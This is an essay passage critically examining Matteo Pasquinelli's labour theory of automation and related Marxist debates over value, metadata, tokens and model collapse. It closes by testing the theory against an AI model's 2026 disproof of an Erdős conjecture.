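### Immaterial labour and the measure of value

George Caffentzis, whose 2013 essay collection appeared in Spanish as *En letras de sangre y fuego*, also defends Marx's claim that machines can't create value. In a 2007 essay, he used the history of early computing to argue against the idea of immaterial labour, which Negri had developed with Michael Hardt. The Jacquard loom influenced Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine. According to Caffentzis, Babbage thought he was applying an industrial device to mathematics, and failed to see that labour in general had a mathematical side. If so, the role of knowledge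 in production was not new in the 1990s.

Pasquinelli replies that this history supports the idea of cognitive capitalism. His reply is reasonable, because his own claim that industrial workers were already information workers also implies that immaterial labour is old. Caffentzis's objection is stronger against Vercellone, who treats cognitive capitalism as a separate stage after industry.

Frederick Harry Pitts criticises the "postoperaists", the writers who carried operaismo into the debate about knowledge work, for inferring from changes in labour that value can no longer be measured. *Against Autonomy* traces this inference in Hardt and Negri, who hold that immaterial work exceeds every standard of measurement. Pitts argues from the "New Reading of Marx", which treats value as a social form, something products have because of how people in a market society relate to one another. On this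 approach, producers discover what their work counts for when they sell the result, whether that work was manual or mental, so a change in the kind of work doesn't make value impossible to measure.

This criticism only partly applies to Pasquinelli, since he thinks that metadata measure value (though in 2011 he wavered between calling them a unit of measure and a unit of "dis-measure"). But a value-form theorist would say that a PageRank score has no value until somebody buys something, and that the measure is then the buyer's money. Pasquinelli could reply that the ranking influences which sales take place. It does, but so does a shop's location, and nobody treats location as a measure of value.

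Celis accepts the concept of the society of metadata and asks how this society changes time. The theorist Franco Berardi had argued that information keeps accelerating beyond what human attention can follow. Celis objects that Berardi treats human time as a fixed standard outside history, when in fact capitalism made abstract hours the measure of work. Celis prefers Guattari's distinction between human time, meaning those abstract hours, and machinic time, which belongs to larger arrangements of people, media and software. A television viewer, for example, is both a consumer choosing a programme and a component that feeds information back into the system. Celis concludes that metadata have replaced direct labour time as the main source of surplus value.

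Pasquinelli's 2011 essay supplies an answer, since it holds that only workers produce surplus value. Machinic time also has no unit. One can say that four of eight working hours are surplus, but Celis offers no way to measure how much a viewer contributes. Celis could respond with Deleuze and Guattari's view that surplus value no longer has a definite location, but then it is hard to see how anyone could check whether metadata had overtaken labour time as the main source of surplus value.

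In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli cites the article for Alquati's distinction between two kinds of information and looks for a new measure in tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. Companies also charge for the use of their models by the token, so tokens, unlike PageRank scores, have a price. But the price doesn't show how many hours of work went into the text on which a company trained its model.

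## How the article led to a labour theory of automation

The 2014 article was about what workers' information adds to products and profits, while Pasquinelli's later work is mostly about how workers' knowledge shapes the design of machines. His labour theory of automation holds that machines develop by capturing a division of labour that people have already worked out. In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, written in June 2024, he contrasts this with two more familiar explanations, in which engineers apply science or a solitary genius has an idea. He takes the theory from Adam Smith, Charles Babbage and Marx, and doesn't present it as new.

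### From divided work to a machine

Smith wrote in 1776 that the invention of labour-saving machines seemed "originally owing to the division of labour". Babbage developed this remark into a sequence of steps in his 1832 manual on manufacturing. An employer splits a job into processes until each is simple enough for a single tool. Someone then joins the tools and drives them from one source of power, making a machine.

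Babbage's best example came from arithmetic. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous new tables of logarithms, and he divided the calculation the way pin-makers divided their work in Smith's account. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second group worked out the starting numbers. Between sixty and eighty people, most of whom knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, did the rest.

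Adding and subtracting were enough because of the method of differences. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 more than the last. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25, without any multiplication. Logarithms don't follow such a neat pattern, but a polynomial comes close enough over a short stretch of the table, and repeated differences of a polynomial always end in a constant.

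Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do these additions with toothed wheels. He never finished it, but it was meant to take over the work of de Prony's largest group and leave the mathematicians' work to them. In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli concludes that computation began as the automation of divided mental labour.

Marx extended the idea to industry in general. In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019), Pasquinelli follows him from an 1847 polemic through the *Grundrisse* to *Capital*. The polemic was against Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who thought machinery was the opposite of the division of labour. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx writes that the division of labour makes workers' operations more and more mechanical, until a mechanism can take their place. In *Capital*, he argues that the steam engine caused no industrial revolution for about a century after its invention, and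 that manufacturers needed a better one only once they had machines that worked many tools at a time.

The "Babbage principle", which the American Marxist Harry Braverman named in 1974, is about the price of labour. Suppose calculating a table takes 10 hours of mathematics and 90 hours of addition, and that a mathematician costs 10 francs an hour and an adder 1 franc. If mathematicians do everything, the table costs 1,000 francs. If adders do the addition, it costs 190. The employer saves 810 francs without buying a machine, so the principle can hold even where there is no automation for the labour theory to explain.

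Pasquinelli's 2019 essay argues that the principle helped Marx develop the idea of relative surplus value. The link is looser than he suggests, because relative surplus value depends on cheaper labour-power, whereas de Prony stopped paying experts to do easy work. But Marx did connect the two in one way, by arguing that simple jobs need less training, which makes labour-power itself cheaper.

### What happened to the information machine

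In 2017 Pasquinelli was still trying to combine an "energy theory of labor" with an "information theory of labor", in which workers give form to energy and matter. He also kept the concept of machinic surplus value and, following Deleuze and Guattari, divided it into a surplus value of flow (labour and energy) and a surplus value of code (information and knowledge).

In *Labour, Energy, and Information as Historical Configurations*, Pasquinelli (2022) amends that essay, now writing that information "is not value" and that it measures value because it measures labour. He builds on the Polish historian Witold Kula, who showed that units of measurement came out of social conflict. Some Russian peasants, for example, called it a sin to calculate the harvest, since they gained nothing by counting. Pasquinelli also draws on the historian of science Norton Wise, who argued that the steam engine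 connected the economists' idea of labour with the engineers' idea of work (force multiplied by distance). Pasquinelli suggests that the telegraph did something similar for mental labour. Telegraphy reduced messages to countable signals, and information theory grew out of the problem of sending them.

This improves on the claim that code turns information into value. But bits are a poor measure of labour too, as the example of the Olivetti parts inspector showed. Pasquinelli concedes in the same essay that it is still unclear what information measures.

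Pasquinelli keeps Alquati's two kinds of information in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). In the passage on Olivetti, he uses them to answer the historian James Beniger, who had explained information technology by the need to control a booming economy. Pasquinelli argues that labour conflicts mattered as well. The separately published version of that passage mentions neither machinic surplus value nor the society of metadata. Neither term appears in Omodeo's account of the book's argument in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, or in the 2025 lecture. The book may still use the terms in passing, but its main argument doesn't seem to need them.

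### Four kinds of theory

Pasquinelli now sorts theories of automation into four kinds. All four could be true of the clamp imagined earlier for Olivetti's typebars, but each would explain it differently. A value theory would explain that the company paid for the clamp because it made typewriters cheaper to produce. A labour theory would explain its shape, which copied the way assemblers held the arm. A metric theory would begin with the reject counts that led the engineer to the typebars. A standpoint theory would start from social conflict, and might explain the timing if the assemblers had just gone on strike over piece rates.

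The term "standpoint" comes from feminist theory, and Pasquinelli includes work on gender and race as well as class. One of his examples is Ruth Schwartz Cowan's finding that household machines gave women more work. He also finds three of the four kinds in Capital, where Marx discusses relative surplus value first, then the division of labour and machinery, and then the struggle between workers and machines. The lecture covers them in reverse order.

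The 2024 essay by Pasquinelli and colleagues divides his contribution into three main categories, value, labour and metric theory, with metric theory as common ground between the other two. Metric theory probably became a separate category mainly because of the Perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed from 1957. The Perceptron had a camera with 400 light sensors in a square grid, and it learned by trial and error to sort images into two classes. Pasquinelli argues that its mathematics came from psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities, in which Rosenblatt had trained. The usual account is that Rosenblatt imitated nerve cells.

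Pasquinelli calls this a case of "the labour theory (or metric theory) of automation", but it fits only the metric theory. De Prony's adders did the additions that Babbage wanted his engine to do. But the people who took intelligence tests weren't sorting images for a living, and nobody had divided that job among them.

Pasquinelli has moved Alquati within the scheme. The 2024 essay places him among the standpoint theorists, beside Panzieri and Tronti, so his main point becomes the political claim that workers are an active force in technical change. The lecture discusses him under labour theories, straight after Braverman's account of how managers took knowledge away from the shop floor, and his main point becomes that workers' small decisions are material for later machines. This placing fits Alquati's definition of information better, but it needs more support from his evidence, which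 included no such machine. The earlier placing fits co-research and the unpublished part of the Olivetti essay on the workers' struggle. Pasquinelli says that the categories overlap, so he can hold both views.

### Microwork, tokens and "eigencapital"

The lecture applies each kind of theory to AI. For the standpoint theory, Pasquinelli looks at microwork, meaning small online tasks that companies pay for by the piece. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform labelled the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset important to the development of modern image recognition. Their work is also good evidence for the labour theory, because engineers used the labellers' judgements, stored in the dataset, to train models to make the same judgements without the labellers.

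Pasquinelli then describes the whole AI industry as a machine for extracting and automating such "microtasks". He says that workers now have to buy tokens to work, and so pay to automate part of their own jobs. In 2024 he argued that AI automates small tasks rather than whole jobs and will leave everyone with more work. The emphasis on small tasks has dated quickly, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

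Pasquinelli calls the form that value takes in AI "eigencapital". The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy were the first to use the word for a position that a person has, calculated from many kinds of data. Like a credit score, this position can work for or against the person. The prefix comes from "eigenvector", a vector that a given transformation stretches or shrinks without turning. The PageRank scores in the three-page example form an eigenvector.

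Pasquinelli transfers the word from people to AI models. He defines a model's eigencapital as the ratio of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to the size of its dataset, and treats this ratio as an index of living labour turning into dead labour. But the ratio can fall sharply even when a model takes in far more human writing, as two models from the AI company DeepMind show. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, a ratio of about 0.93. Its successor Chinchilla performed better with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, a ratio of 0.05. Inverting the ratio wouldn't help much, since doubling both the parameters and the data would leave it unchanged. The ratio also leaves out hours and wages, which a measure of relative surplus value would need.

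### Profit, long waves and model collapse

The second half of the lecture turns to the economy as a whole, starting with Marx's formula for the rate of profit:

p = s / (c + v)

Here s is surplus value, c is constant capital and v is variable capital. Suppose workers at the firm in the earlier re-equipment example produce 100 of surplus value. The firm's rate of profit is 100/(100 + 100), or 50%, before it re-equips and 100/(300 + 100), or 25%, afterwards. Pasquinelli mistakenly says that the rate of profit is also the rate of exploitation, which is s/v, or 100% in both cases.

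The rate of profit doesn't have to fall. If cheaper goods halve the value of wages to 50, the same workers produce 150 of surplus value, and the rate recovers to 150/350, or about 43%. Pasquinelli also points out that AI may create new jobs, which would add surplus value, and that workers' resistance raises wages and encourages firms to automate. He reads the formula as describing a cycle.

Pasquinelli's account of the cycle relies on the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, who studied decades-long waves of growth and stagnation. Mandel thought slumps came from inside the economy, but recoveries depended on outside events such as wars and defeats of the labour movement. Pasquinelli suggests that AI is similarly a response to the global protest movements and to the ambitions of knowledge workers. He doesn't name any company or investor that developed AI for this reason.

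He then compares the falling rate of profit with model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in Nature in 2024. When each generation of a model trains on the output of the last, rare cases disappear and quality declines. For Pasquinelli, this shows that automation always depends on fresh living labour. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided collapse when the original human data stayed in the training set alongside the generated data.

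The lecture also claims that language models are "increasingly struggling" to produce consistent output because of model collapse, and that the social order of AI has begun to decline. The claim about the models was wrong, because they improved greatly over the following year.

### Does resemblance show causation?

In *Beyond the Schism*, Pasquinelli warns against arguing from similarities of form. He criticises Franz Borkenau, who derived the mechanical thinking of early modern science directly from the division of labour, and Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who traced Greek philosophy to coined money. He says an analogy belongs at the start of a hypothesis and shouldn't be used as a thesis. Yet in a lecture the next year, he finds a "structural isomorphism" between labour, automation and the commodity, and offers it as support for the labour theory.

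De Prony's workshop is stronger evidence than that, because Babbage wrote about it. But the mathematics is older than the workshop. Henry Briggs used differences to fill in logarithm tables in the 1620s, and Johann Helfrich Müller, an engineer in the Hessian army, described a difference machine in 1786, before de Prony's project began. The workshop may well have encouraged Babbage, but the idea of such a machine did not depend on first dividing the work among eighty people.

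Pasquinelli could reply that the method of differences came out of the labour of calculation. Marziali (2025), in a review also titled *The Eye of the Master*, quotes Pasquinelli's claim that labour invents tools, which then open up new scientific fields. That is plausible, but it makes "labour" mean any practical activity, including a mathematician's, whereas the original theory was about employers who split up jobs.

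Marx also allowed for exceptions. In the Grundrisse he says that once large-scale industry is advanced enough, "invention then becomes a business" and firms apply science directly to production. He thought most machinery had not arisen this way, but it is a fair description of an AI laboratory. In a footnote in Capital, he adds that inventors once tried to build a locomotive with two feet, like a horse's, and that machines lose their resemblance to older tools as mechanics advances.

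Machine learning is also difficult for the theory to explain. A company trains a self-driving car on recordings of people driving, without first splitting the driver's job into simple operations for different workers. Pasquinelli answers that machine learning is the "automation of automation", meaning that the system finds the pattern in people's behaviour that an engineer would once have had to find. Levant (2023), in *Matteo Pasquinelli’s The Eye of the Master*, describes the result as automating an abstracted division of labour across society. This is a good description of learning from examples. But the lecture goes on to call all knowledge "a division of labour at large", and on that definition any machine that handles knowledge would confirm the theory.

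### The critics

Kohlbry (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, written for *Critical Inquiry*. Pasquinelli promises in the first half of the book to show how particular divisions of labour shaped machines, but the second half is mainly a history of ideas about neural networks. Kohlbry says the account of the Perceptron doesn't "concretely explain" how social relations drive the development of technology. He also says the book's method isn't designed to bring out the voices of the people these technologies harm.

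Pasquinelli replied two weeks later. He was angry about the remark on voices, which he thought reversed the book's politics, and he mentioned his own working-class background. He said the book was a socio-technical history and was never meant as co-research or ethnography. He also accused Kohlbry of judging it from an undeclared commitment to value-form theory, the approach behind Pitts's criticism of the postoperaists. But Kohlbry doesn't argue for value-form theory in the review (Pasquinelli finds it in Kohlbry's other work), and Pasquinelli doesn't answer the point about the Perceptron.

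The dispute with value-form theory continues. The media theorist Seb Franklin argues that digital information resembles economic value so closely because value was already a kind of information. Pasquinelli replies in a 2022 essay that people were measuring land, grain and work long before coined money, so abstraction can't have begun with money. This is a good objection to Sohn-Rethel's history, but a weaker one to the more modest view that modern employers divide work and buy machines in order to sell at a profit, so the division of labour already reflects the market. Pasquinelli accepts much of this, and says that labour and value theories can hardly be separated.

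Marziali finds the theory internally coherent but thinks it leaves out what people do with these technologies, and would like to see it tested against a history of everyday use. Hall, in *30-Second Book Review No.3*, written as a mock chatbot prompt, objects to letting a nineteenth-century theory settle the politics of AI in advance. Pasquinelli does say that machines could embody different social relations under a different economic system. But like Panzieri, he doesn't describe one, so Marziali's request for detail seems the more useful criticism.

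### A proof that no worker had produced

Neither Pasquinelli nor these reviewers discuss the following case, but it tests his theory separately. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. For large n, Erdős found that suitably scaled square grids give many such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The model could not have copied this result from a mathematician, because none had produced it.

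A theory of how machines are designed doesn't have to explain everything they make. An account of how the Jacquard loom came about needn't predict the pattern on a particular piece of silk. If the labour theory is only that AI models depend on the past work of mathematicians, programmers and other writers, the disproof doesn't contradict it.

Pasquinelli often goes further than this. In 2017 he defined automation as "the imitation of old rules" and autonomy as the invention of new ones, and he describes AI models as imitating labour and collective behaviour. If he argued that the model followed old rules of proof and merely reached a new conclusion, the same would be true of human mathematicians, and we don't usually say that they are only imitating. The Difference Engine isn't a good comparison either, because de Prony's adders could have found any new number it would have printed by following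 their instructions, whereas nobody had instructions for finding a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

The case also weakens the lecture's argument about living labour. In mathematics, developers can train a model on whether its answers are correct, so it can improve without a constant supply of new human proofs. People still have to choose the problems and build the checking systems, and much other work has no such test of correctness. But "imitation" is too narrow a word for what a model learns this way. A labour theory of AI that covers its results as well as its design would have to explain how past work can lead to something none of the workers knew.
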